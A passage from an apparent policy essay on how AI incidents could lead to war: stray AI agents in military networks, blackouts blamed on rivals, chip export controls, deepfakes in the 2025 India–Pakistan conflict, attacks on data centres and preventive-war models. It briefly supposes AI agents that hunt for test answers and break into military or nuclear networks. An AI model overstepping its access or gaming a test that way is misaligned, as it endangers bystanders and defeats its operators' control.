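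Even very costly attacks have followed this pattern. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malicious software aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. The United States and Britain took nearly eight months to blame Russia publicly, and the United States then imposed sanctions.

Public attitudes may make armed retaliation less likely. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains*, Kreps and Schneider (2019) gave Americans descriptions of attacks that did similar damage by different means. People were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack. This suggests that people react to the kind of weapon as well as the damage, which creates a barrier to escalation like the firebreaks on Kahn's ladder. But this was a survey of the public, and leaders who have secret intelligence and whose citizens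 have been killed may react differently.

States can use cyber operations instead of force. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes, and US forces reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. The best-known cases of bombing hackers involved enemies the attacker was already fighting. An American drone killed an Islamic State hacker in Syria in 2015, and in 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's cyber unit.

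This is strong evidence about cyber operations in general, but it may be less reliable for stray agents. Most past attackers were people who wanted to avoid war and could choose their targets accordingly, so their restraint may have kept the peace as much as the victims' did. An agent searching for test answers has no such reason to avoid a missile base.

### Speed, scale and nuclear targets

A government faces pressure to respond quickly to a break-in when the damage continues or officials expect it to get worse. An AI agent's speed does not create that pressure by itself. If the damage is done and the intruder has gone, the government can spend months on attribution, as governments did after NotPetya.

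Automated defences could shorten the time available. Breaking Defense reports that after a wargame set in 2027, the US Army was considering giving its defensive agents more autonomy, especially in wartime. An agent that only disconnects an infected computer is unlikely to provoke anyone, but one that attacks the source of an intrusion would repeat the mistake of the coastal battery in the strait. It might also hit a bystander's computer, since intruders often work through other people's machines.

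The potential scale of attacks is a more serious concern. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects because attackers had too few experts, struggled to predict results and had to work within complicated secrecy rules. He expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. If he is right, the decades of restraint are partly due to how hard it was to carry out very damaging attacks.

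More break-ins would also make it more likely that at least one leads to military force. Even if none of 250 past operations had done so, the risk could have been as high as about 1.2% per operation, because at that rate 250 operations in a row would still pass without force about one time in twenty. At the same rate, 1,000 break-ins by AI agents would lead to force about 12 times. This is an upper limit, not a forecast, and it assumes that each break-in is as provocative as a state's operation, which the 2026 cases were not.

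Past restraint is least reassuring when the target is a nuclear system. Russia's published nuclear policy allows it to consider using nuclear weapons if an enemy attack on critical government or military sites undermines Russia's ability to retaliate. The 2018 US nuclear review listed attacks on warning and command systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead to a nuclear response, and neither policy excludes cyberattacks.

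An AI agent that got into an early-warning network might only be looking for data, and its operator might not know it was there. The officials who found it could not be sure that their radar screens were still accurate. If they had another warning system, they could disconnect the affected one and rely on that. Otherwise, they would have to judge the intruder's purpose without knowing whether missiles were already on the way.

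## How could an economic shock caused by AI lead to fighting?

An economic shock caused by AI could lead to fighting if a government blamed a rival for an accident. When a power grid or a payment system fails, officials may need weeks to learn whether anybody attacked it, whereas if they find an AI agent in a military network, they at least know that someone's software got in. A government might also cut off a rival's supply of computer chips, mass unemployment might tempt a leader into a foreign crisis, and technology companies might help one side in a war and become targets.

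### A blackout blamed on a rival

Suppose an AI system that balances a country's electricity supply misreads a sensor and disconnects a large power station. Other power lines overload and shut off automatically, and within minutes the blackout spreads to a neighbouring country. Card payments stop and port cranes lose power. The neighbouring government, already in a territorial dispute with the first country, concludes that the blackout was sabotage and strikes back.

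An AI accident that harms the economy is plausible. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026), of RAND, applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, especially when a fault spreads faster than people can respond. Power grids were like this before anyone added AI agents to them. Jackson cites a survey of companies already using AI in which only one in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. But he is concerned with what such accidents would cost the economy, and he does not argue that they would cause wars.

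A software fault contributed to a blackout that cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada on 14 August 2003. An alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working without warning, so the operators did not realise that their lines were failing. Canadian officials first blamed lightning in New York State and then a fire at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and American officials denied both. Some American politicians thought the trouble had started in Canada, and a group claiming links to al-Qaeda said it was responsible. The two governments quickly set up a joint task force, which traced the blackout to Ohio within about three months and found no evidence of sabotage.

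Allies could share their records, but rivals might refuse to. Mumbai lost power in October 2020, four months after Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly battle in the Himalayas. In February 2021, the American company Recorded Future reported that hackers linked to China had targeted India's power sector. A state minister then suggested that sabotage might have caused the blackout. India's national power minister blamed human error, and China denied involvement. India did not retaliate with force. The two armies had just begun pulling back from part of the disputed border, which may have made the Indian government less eager to accuse anyone.

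The Mumbai case suggests how investigators could find real evidence against the wrong culprit. States do hide malicious software in one another's infrastructure, so investigators may find it after an outage it did not cause. Suppose 10 of every 100 large outages are sabotage and the other 90 are accidents. If investigators find such software after all 10 acts of sabotage and after 36 (40%) of the accidents, they will find it after 46 outages, of which only 10, or 22%, were sabotage.

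Engineers can usually restore power after a blackout without knowing who caused it, which gives a government time to investigate. The government would have less time if the blackout also disabled radars or a naval base during a military stand-off.

### Cutting off the chips

An AI incident could also lead a government to use economic pressure. If the United States blamed China for a break-in or a blackout, it might tighten its export controls, which require companies to get a licence before they sell certain goods abroad. Officials may see this as a safe alternative to force, but whether it is safe also depends on how China responds.

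The United States can apply this pressure because very few companies can make the best AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of them, and TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, largely in Taiwan. TSMC relies on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Washington claims authority over many foreign-made chips if their makers use American technology, so it can forbid a Taiwanese factory from supplying a Chinese customer. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), call this a "chokepoint effect," in which a state with authority over a hub that everyone uses can shut others out. Using a chokepoint gives the victims a strong reason to build their own alternative, so the leverage may not last.

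The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with those rules, but reversed that decision in the summer. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering sales of the more powerful H200 case by case, while still barring sales of Nvidia's best chips. Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying American chips, so the January rule is a poor guide to how many chips China can get in late 2026.

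China has a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in cars and missiles. It required export licences for several of them in April 2025 and announced much broader controls that October. After a deal with Washington, it suspended the broader controls for one year, until November 2026.

### Does dependence prevent war or invite it?

The traditional liberal argument is that countries that trade heavily have more to lose by fighting. In Fearon's bargaining model, losing trade makes war worse for both sides, which widens the range of deals they would accept. People sometimes call Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield" because a war that stopped its factories would hurt Chinese electronics companies along with everyone else.

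Dale Copeland, in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), argues that whether an economic shock leads to war depends on what leaders expect to happen to trade. Suppose continued trade is worth 100 to a state, losing it is worth −50, and going to war is worth 10. If leaders see a 60% chance that trade will continue, peace is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to them, and they have no reason to fight. If they see only a 30% chance, peace is worth 30 − 35 = −5, and war looks better, even though the state is just as dependent on trade.

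His argument fits Japan in 1941 quite well. Japan bought roughly 80% of its oil from the United States until July, when Washington froze Japanese assets and cut off the oil. With its reserves running down, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December and went on to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. But Japan was already expanding by force when it lost its oil. It had been fighting in China since 1937, and Washington imposed the embargo in response to Japan's occupation of southern Indochina.

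The comparison with Taiwan is weaker still, because an invader could repair and use captured oil wells but probably not a captured chip plant. In 2022 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told CNN that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable, since they rely on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Seizing the plants would therefore do little to replace the chips that Washington had denied Beijing.

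Export controls could still weaken the silicon shield. If China cannot buy the best chips anyway, a war that stopped the plants making them would hurt China less, but would hurt the United States as much as before. That would narrow the range of possible deals. The effect is limited because AI chips are a small part of what China would lose. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10 trillion and reduce China's output by about 17% in the first year. China's claim to Taiwan is also decades older than Taiwan's chip industry.

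So far China has answered the chip controls with economic measures, and nobody has used force over them. But the controls are only a few years old, and in that time China could still obtain some advanced chips and hope to develop its own. China might be less restrained if it were cut off completely during a Taiwan crisis, particularly if its leaders also feared that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead in AI.

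### Unemployment and diversionary war

Jackson warns that AI could put enough people out of work to provoke a violent backlash. A leader facing such unrest might start a confrontation abroad to distract the public and unite it behind the government. Political scientists call this diversionary war.

Foreign crises can make leaders more popular. President George H. W. Bush's approval rating reached 89% after the Gulf War of 1991, although he lost the election the following year. The standard example of a government starting a conflict to distract from trouble at home is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands, which came three days after large protests against the military government on 30 March 1982.

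Even that example is doubtful. Taylor Fravel, in *The Limits of Diversion* (2010), examined the Falklands invasion and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus because the theory should work well for both. He found little evidence that domestic unrest drove either decision, and concluded that the territorial disputes were a better explanation. The Argentine government had been planning an invasion for months before the protests.

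Statistical studies disagree about whether leaders use force abroad to distract from trouble at home. In *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis. An insecure leader has good reason to avoid a war that could go badly. But in *Rivalry and Diversionary Uses of Force* (2004), Sara Mitchell and Brandon Prins found that economic trouble, measured by inflation, made force more likely between established rivals. Other governments may also avoid provoking a leader who seems to want a fight, so counting crises could understate how often leaders are tempted to start one as a distraction.

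Unrest can also make governments more conciliatory. In an earlier study of China's border disputes, Fravel found that its leaders often offered territorial compromises when they faced threats to their rule at home. Soldiers suppressing riots also cannot fight abroad. In 1812 the British government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites, workers smashing textile machines, while it was fighting Napoleon.

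Unemployment may be more dangerous if it changes who governs. The Nazi party won 2.6% of the German vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, when about six million Germans were out of work. The Depression helped bring Hitler to power, but he wanted a war of conquest for reasons other than distracting the unemployed. He started it six years after taking office, when Germany had nearly full employment. A study limited to wars that began during economic slumps would miss this connection.

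No country has yet had mass unemployment caused by AI. If one does, unemployment will probably rise over months or years, which gives the government time to respond with benefits, public jobs or repression, all less risky than a war.

### Chinese companies and the Iran war

Private companies were already selling wartime intelligence when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The day before, the Chinese company MizarVision had described seven American F-22 fighters parked at Ovda, an Israeli air base. FlightGlobal's *Chinese intelligence company tracking US military assets during Iran operations* reports that MizarVision also tracked two American aircraft carriers, and that Iran later attacked several of the places the company had shown.

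IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops* reports that MizarVision bought commercial satellite images and used machine learning to label the aircraft, radars and fuel stores in them, so it apparently did not need its own spy satellites. The labelling took a few minutes, compared with the hours intelligence agencies had needed. IBTimes UK also cites an ABC News report that American defence intelligence officials believed Iran's Revolutionary Guards were using the results to plan strikes.

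How much this helped Iran is unclear. Some of the targets were large, long-established air bases whose locations were already widely known, and attacks that follow a post may be unrelated to it. Experts quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* suspected that such companies exaggerate. Another Hangzhou company, Jing'an Technology, published what it claimed was a recording of communications between two American stealth bombers, and later deleted it. American officials doubted that Chinese firms could intercept such communications.

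Washington imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies on 8 May. The U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of that date accused them of quite different things:

| Company | Accusation |
|---|---|
| MizarVision | Published open-source images showing US military activity |
| The Earth Eye | Provided satellite imagery to Iran |
| Chang Guang | Collected images of US and allied bases to support Iranian requests |

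These differences affect whether an enemy may lawfully attack the people involved. Under the law of armed conflict, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. In its 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross treats passing on targeting information for a specific attack as direct participation. That probably covers someone who sends a missile crew the position of an aircraft, but probably not someone who posts a labelled photograph publicly, even if the crew finds it just as useful.

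The most serious allegation concerns an attack on 17 July, when Iranian missiles killed three American soldiers at an air base in Jordan. A *Wall Street Journal* report, republished by Hindustan Times as *U.S. links Chinese satellite imagery to Iranian strike that killed three troops*, says that Iran obtained detailed pictures of the base from Chinese entities before and after the attack. The unnamed American officials behind the story did not identify the entities, accuse Beijing of direct involvement, or claim that AI had analysed the pictures. An Iranian company could have analysed them, since the U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 24 August accuses one, Dadenegar, of using commercial Chinese imagery to support military targeting.

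China demanded proof. Its embassy accused critics of "maliciously linking and smearing other countries", according to The Times of Israel's *Chinese entities gave Iran satellite images before deadly strike*. Ryan Fedasiuk, a researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Beijing can deny responsibility for ostensibly private companies even when they act at its direction. This deniability lets China help a partner without entering the war and lets the United States punish a company without accusing China of killing its soldiers.

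The American response was mild for an allegation this serious. Trump wanted good relations with Xi Jinping, whom he was due to meet in September, and his officials publicly played down the effect of Chinese help. If no summit had been planned, or if 300 people had died instead of three, they might have found it harder to stop at sanctions.

### Attacks on data centres

Iran attacked data centres in two periods of the war. At the start of March, its drones hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another damaged a third in Bahrain by landing nearby. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting, in a statement quoted by The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption as localised and limited, partly because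 Amazon spreads its services over several buildings.

Iran soon threatened other companies. The New Republic's *Iran to Target Tech Companies Like Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that on 11 March a news agency tied to the Revolutionary Guards published a list of American companies' offices and infrastructure in the Gulf and Israel, calling them "Iran's new targets". Iranian officials linked the wider campaign to an Israeli attack on a bank branch in Tehran.

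The second round came in July. Altawell (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, reported the Revolutionary Guards' claim that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Bloomberg then compared European satellite images with Iran's photographs and confirmed damage at two sites. Clubic's headline, *D'après les images satellite, l'Iran a bien détruit les data centers d'Amazon*, described the sites as destroyed, but an analyst cited in the article said the images did not show how bad the damage was. The US government had asked American satellite companies to limit their pictures of the region, which made Iran's claims harder for outsiders to check.

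Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reported in September that the damage had left Amazon unable to restore the Bahrain facility or part of its Emirati operation. The threats continued in November, when the Iranian news agency Mehr released an AI-made video of the offices of Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX exploding, according to iefimerida's *«Μετάνοια ή καταστροφή»* (2026).

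Iran said it targeted Amazon in Bahrain because the company supported the US military's use of AI, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims*. The law of armed conflict may allow an attack on a data centre if the centre makes an effective contribution to military operations, destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. It is difficult to judge whether the harm would be excessive when the same building may serve an army, a hospital and several banks, and the operator does not disclose what each computer is used for.

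A company's military work can draw another country into a war, because an attack on the company's buildings also hits the country where they stand. Attacks meant to punish Amazon also hit Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and either country could have responded with force.

### Which routes have actually led to force

Of the four routes, only the involvement of companies has a documented case of armed attack. In that case, the war had already begun and Iran chose its targets deliberately, so it is evidence that AI companies can widen a war, but much weaker evidence that they could start one. Infrastructure failures have led to false accusations, and chip controls have led to economic retaliation, but the claim that either could lead to armed force rests on theory. The theory is more persuasive for chips because they matter to a dispute over Taiwan that might lead to war anyway. Diversionary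 war after AI job losses has the weakest support, because the job losses have not happened and research is mixed on whether leaders respond to trouble at home by attacking someone abroad.

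## How could AI-made falsehoods push leaders toward force?

A forgery can make people angry or afraid when nothing has happened, whereas a blackout or a chip embargo does real damage before anyone argues about blame. Using AI to make a forgery is misuse because the forger means to deceive. The false report about the Chinese ship, by contrast, was apparently an honest mistake inside the US military.

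Forgeries could push leaders toward force by deceiving the leaders themselves, by enraging the public so much that leaders are afraid to back down, or by becoming so common that nobody believes a true reassurance. One good fake might be enough to deceive a leader, but it would probably take many to make people stop believing true reassurances.

### Deceiving the people who decide

In 2008, long before software could copy voices, a hoax phone call led Pakistan to put its air force on high alert. On 28 November, while gunmen were still fighting in Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened war. The real minister, Pranab Mukherjee, denied making the call when the US secretary of state asked him about it.

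Such a call would be easier to fake now. In June 2025 someone posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, sent AI-made voice and text messages to senior officials, including three foreign ministers, apparently without success.

Military planners may be vulnerable too. GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* (2026) describes a NATO exercise in late 2025 that tested them with deepfakes, which are video or audio that AI has made or altered to imitate a real person. Even experienced planners proved susceptible. But this finding comes from Reality Defender, which supplied the deepfakes and sells software for detecting them.

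### The price of backing down

Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public threat. Fearon developed the idea in 1994, and it fits into his bargaining model. In the earlier example, A would accept no less than 0.5 of the prize and B would concede up to 0.7. Suppose both leaders have publicly sworn to fight rather than compromise, and breaking that promise would hurt each of them as much as losing 0.15 of the prize. A now needs at least 0.65 and B will concede only 0.55, so there is no deal. If only A's leader had made the promise, they could still have agreed to give A between 0.65 and 0.7.

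Audience costs can also keep the peace, because a threat is more believable when backing down would hurt the leader politically. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, a survey experiment with Americans, found public threats only slightly more convincing than private ones.

Leaders face audience costs, the political penalty at home for backing down, only after they have made a threat, so a forgery does not create these costs by itself. It might make voters angry enough to demand a threat, or less willing to forgive a retreat. A deepfake could also show a leader making a threat they never made, but the leader could then disown it.

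*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs, from a survey of Americans about imaginary crises. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher when the president threatened force and then stayed out than when he stayed out from the start. The gap grew with the level of escalation, but according to *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager 2024), Tomz found this increase when the president backed down after fighting had begun, not when he backed down after a show of force. If so, a forgery that enrages the public may do more to prolong a war than to start one.

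Leaders can limit how much support they lose by backing down. *Is there a Trump effect?* describes an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition in which Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for backing down. Both he and Barack Obama lost less support if they explained that retreat was in America's interest. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) argues that earlier research overestimates audience costs, because voters care more about whether a leader seems competent than about the country's reputation. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard wrote in 2011 that leaders usually keep their threats vague enough to leave themselves a way out. A skilful leader would therefore probably lose less than 16 points. But the responses of Americans imagining a distant crisis are a poor guide to how Indians or Pakistanis feel after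 a real attack.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and began missile strikes on 7 May, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May. ISD, a London research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, traced false claims about the conflict on the social network X in *Missiles and misinformation* (2025). The "notes" in the table are user-written corrections that X displays under posts.

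| Falsehood | AI-made? | Views of one post | Correction on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump threatens to "erase Pakistan" | Yes | 793,300 | Note within 24 hours |
| A Pakistani general admits losing two jets | Yes | 824,800 | No note |
| India has destroyed the port of Karachi | No sign of it | 2 million | No note |
| A Pakistani government video includes video-game footage | No | 2.4 million | Note after more than 20 hours |

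Fact-checkers were quicker than X to expose the deepfake of the general, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry. The video appeared on 8 May, and in Pakistan The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* (2025) reported that it was fake the same day. In India, Chatterjee's *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (2025) followed on 9 May, noting that the lips did not match the words. Some newspapers had already run the general's "admission" as news. Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* (2025) names The Statesman and the Free Press Journal among those that later removed their reports.

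Cruder methods helped the Karachi claim spread further. One supporting post used footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia. At least ten Indian news channels reported the supposed attack, and then the port's X account announced heavy damage in a post that the port blamed on a hacker. EBU's *Operation Sindoor drives misinformation online* also describes old war footage and video-game clips circulating with false captions. In this conflict, AI seems to have added to a misinformation problem that would have been serious without it.

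On 15 May Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, repeated a forgery when he told the Senate that Britain's *Daily Telegraph* had called his country's air force the "undisputed king of the skies". Geo News' *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force* confirmed that no such article existed. Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* found signs that AI had made the page, including a misspelt web address. The ceasefire was already five days old, so the mistake embarrassed Dar but did not lead to military action.

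India's official fact-checkers accused Pakistan of *intentionally* endorsing a fake report that Foreign Minister Dar had quoted, according to The Statesman's *Pak Foreign Min embarrassed after quoting fake report on air force supremacy* (2025). Dar may have believed the report was real. If tensions were higher, a government that had been fooled could easily be mistaken for the source of the deception.

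*How social media lies fuelled a rush to war* cites the research group CSOH, which examined 427 especially worrying posts on X and found warnings on only 73. Politicians from India's ruling party reposted some of the false material. But the headline goes further than this evidence, since India's first strikes responded to real killings and came before most of the falsehoods described here. Some of the lies may have made it easier for both sides to stop fighting, because Indians who thought Karachi was in ruins and Pakistanis who thought their air force controlled the skies could both believe they had won.

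### The Rafale pictures

People often cite this conflict as a case of Chinese AI propaganda, based on a report to the US Congress. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 2 U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025) stated that China had used fake accounts to spread AI-generated images of debris from French-made Rafale jets, hoping to sell its own J-35 instead. ThePrint, an Indian news site, quoted a similar passage that attributed the finding to French intelligence.

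The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) corrects errors about China's role, the French intelligence statements and the aircraft China wanted to sell. The new wording describes mislabelled photographs and video-game clips instead of AI images, no longer cites French intelligence, and names the J-10 as the aircraft. The commission still accuses China of actively taking part in a disinformation campaign.

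The campaign may have influenced a government's decision to buy weapons, though not a decision to use force. Chinese diplomats reportedly failed to talk Indonesia out of buying Rafales, but in October Indonesia confirmed it would buy 42 J-10s. Its defence ministry had said it would consider reports of the J-10's performance in the conflict, and the commission thinks some of those reports may have come from the campaign. Indonesia also had genuine evidence to consider, since American officials had told Reuters that a Pakistani J-10 shot down a Rafale.

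### Burning aircraft carriers

Soon after the Iran war began, fake videos showed strikes on the American aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln*, and one user on X claimed that Iranian missiles had sunk it. US Central Command replied that no missile had hit the ship and that those fired "didn't even come close".

It is unclear how many people saw the carrier videos. GovConWire reports that a video-game clip presented as an Israeli F-35 being shot down had millions of views on TikTok. Researchers at Clemson University found at least 62 social media accounts linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and those on X alone had produced 59,403 original posts.

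Refuting a video once did not get rid of it. Ed Payne's fact-check for the website Lead Stories, *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026), traced one AI-made clip to an Instagram post of 17 March. On 7 September an account on X presented the clip as breaking news of an attack on two carriers that had injured dozens of Americans. Lead Stories exposed it the next day, when it had been online for almost six months.

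There is no public evidence that any official acted on these videos. Hegseth, the American defence secretary, dismissed Iran's AI images as an attempt to "lie to their own people". American leaders were hard to fool because the navy could contact a carrier's crew to check whether the ship was on fire. A forged recording of an Iranian general ordering an attack would be much harder to check. The carrier videos were more likely to mislead Iranians, who might then have seen less reason to accept concessions, but nobody has shown that this happened.

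### When nobody believes a true reassurance

In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Two days later it admitted the mistake, and Pakistan did not retaliate. An admission like this can help only if the other side believes it.

Fakes can make people doubt what is real. GovConWire cites a 2023 study of the war in Ukraine in which Irish researchers found people dismissing genuine footage as deepfakes. Official secrecy makes the problem worse. India did not confirm that it had lost any fighter jets until about the end of May 2025, so for weeks even careful readers had no official account to compare with the rumours.

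But governments can talk to each other without social media. On 10 May, the day after the port of Karachi's account announced damage that had not happened, senior Indian and Pakistani officers agreed on the ceasefire by telephone. Widespread disbelief is therefore more likely to stop a government from calming its own public than from reassuring a rival, as long as each side can be sure who is on the line.

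### Persuading a person and moving a government

AI can also argue with people one at a time. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging messages for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI model that tried to persuade them. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to.

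The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. Ordinary people moved it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, winners of an online persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters then trained for about eight hours with the AI that had beaten them, but were still less persuasive than it was. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

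The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

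This is strong evidence that AI can change individual opinions, but weak evidence about whether it could lead a country to war. The participants were paid to spend a quarter of an hour on the conversation, and agreeing with a policy had no consequences for them. If 1% of a country's people had such a conversation and each moved 13 points, average opinion would shift by only 0.13 points. Even a large shift would not determine whether the country went to war, because leaders also have to consider their own intelligence reports, their generals' advice and the damage the enemy could do.

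The effect also fades, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. But a decline over months would help little in a conflict as short as the four-day one between India and Pakistan.

### What state-linked operators do with chatbots

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked in October 2025 for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, then about to become Japan's prime minister. The requested plan included fake emails from foreign residents and efforts to stir up anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

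The user's reports described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on the operators' own computers. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the automation bias study and once worked at the Pentagon, told CNN that the case clearly shows China using AI to improve its information operations (Lyngaas, *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*).

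The part of the Takaichi campaign that OpenAI could find hardly reached anyone. Its most popular YouTube video had four views. In a separate case, accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network, generated seven posts for X from one prompt. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. AI had made the posts easy to write, but the operators still needed an audience.

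OpenAI has continued to find such operations. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who invented American personas and asked ChatGPT for code to automate their work on social media. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel. These reports cover only operators who used OpenAI's models and got caught, so they may miss more successful campaigns.

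### Have fakes ever started a war?

AI-made fakes have so far accompanied wars, but none is known to have started one. India attacked after a massacre, and no public evidence links the American and Israeli decision to attack Iran to a forgery. Even a fake that comes before a war may only be an excuse for it. In 1939 German agents faked a Polish raid on a radio station at Gleiwitz, but Hitler had already decided to invade Poland.

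Older cases give some reason to doubt the sceptical view. In July 1870 Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chancellor, edited a telegram about his king's meeting with the French ambassador to make it sound insulting, and released it to the press. Crowds in Paris called for war, and France declared it six days later. The two governments were already quarrelling over who should take the Spanish throne, so the telegram was not the only cause. Johnson makes a similar argument about disinformation and India's retaliation against Pakistan in 2019. The 2008 hoax call shows that a forgery can put armed forces on alert within hours.

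One well-documented case could overturn the sceptical view. The forgery would have to come before the decision to use force, and there would have to be good reason to think that leaders would have decided differently without it. The best evidence that a fake had deceived leaders would be minutes or testimony showing that officials ordered an attack because they believed it. The best evidence that a fake had worked through public anger would be a leader who turned down an acceptable settlement, aides who said that voters would not have forgiven the leader for accepting it, and polls showing that the fake had changed voters' minds. The best evidence that disbelief had led to force would be a government that dismissed a genuine reassurance as a forgery and then attacked. Governments often keep such records secret for decades, so the first case could happen long before historians can prove it.

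## How could AI in science give states a reason to attack?

A scientific advance made with AI can create a real danger for other states. If AI helped a rival find every missile submarine at sea, or build far better AI, the government that was falling behind might want to strike while it still could. This motive for war requires no accident or deception, but an AI incident could affect the timing, for example if a stray AI agent broke into a foreign laboratory and revealed that its work was years ahead of what anyone had thought.

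### Fighting now because waiting is worse

Two governments can fight a preventive war even if they agree on every fact, including who would win. In Fearon's basic model, a wrong estimate or a bluff prevents a deal. To explain preventive war between governments that agree, the model only has to let the balance of power shift over time.

Suppose states A and B are dividing a prize worth 1 in each of three periods, and the winner of a war keeps the prize for all remaining periods. B is about to make a breakthrough in AI. A's chance of winning a war is 0.5 now and 0.1 from the next period on, and fighting would reduce A's gains by 0.2.

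1. If A fights now, it has an even chance of a prize worth 3 in total. War is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 = 1.3.
2. If A waits and fights in the next period, war is worth only 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.
3. After today, B therefore has no need to leave A anything, because A would gain nothing by fighting for it.
4. The most that B can offer A is the whole of today's prize, so peace is worth at most 1.0.

A chooses war. An equal split of the prize in every period would give each state 1.5, which is better than war for A, and for B if war reduces B's payoff by 0.2 too. But A knows that B would gain by breaking that agreement once B was strong.

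The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If A's chance of winning fell to 0.3 in the second period and to 0.1 only in the third, war in the second period would be worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4 to A. B would have to leave A at least that much, so peace could be worth 1.4 to A, and the two could make a deal. Powell (2006) showed more generally that large, rapid shifts in power prevent such deals.

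Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion without the numbers in *AI and International Security*, a paper published by OpenAI. They consider a country that is permanently behind in AI and can either attack its rival's AI programme or wait. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, the weaker country loses by attacking and can tolerate waiting, but if they arrive abruptly, attacking may look like the smaller loss.

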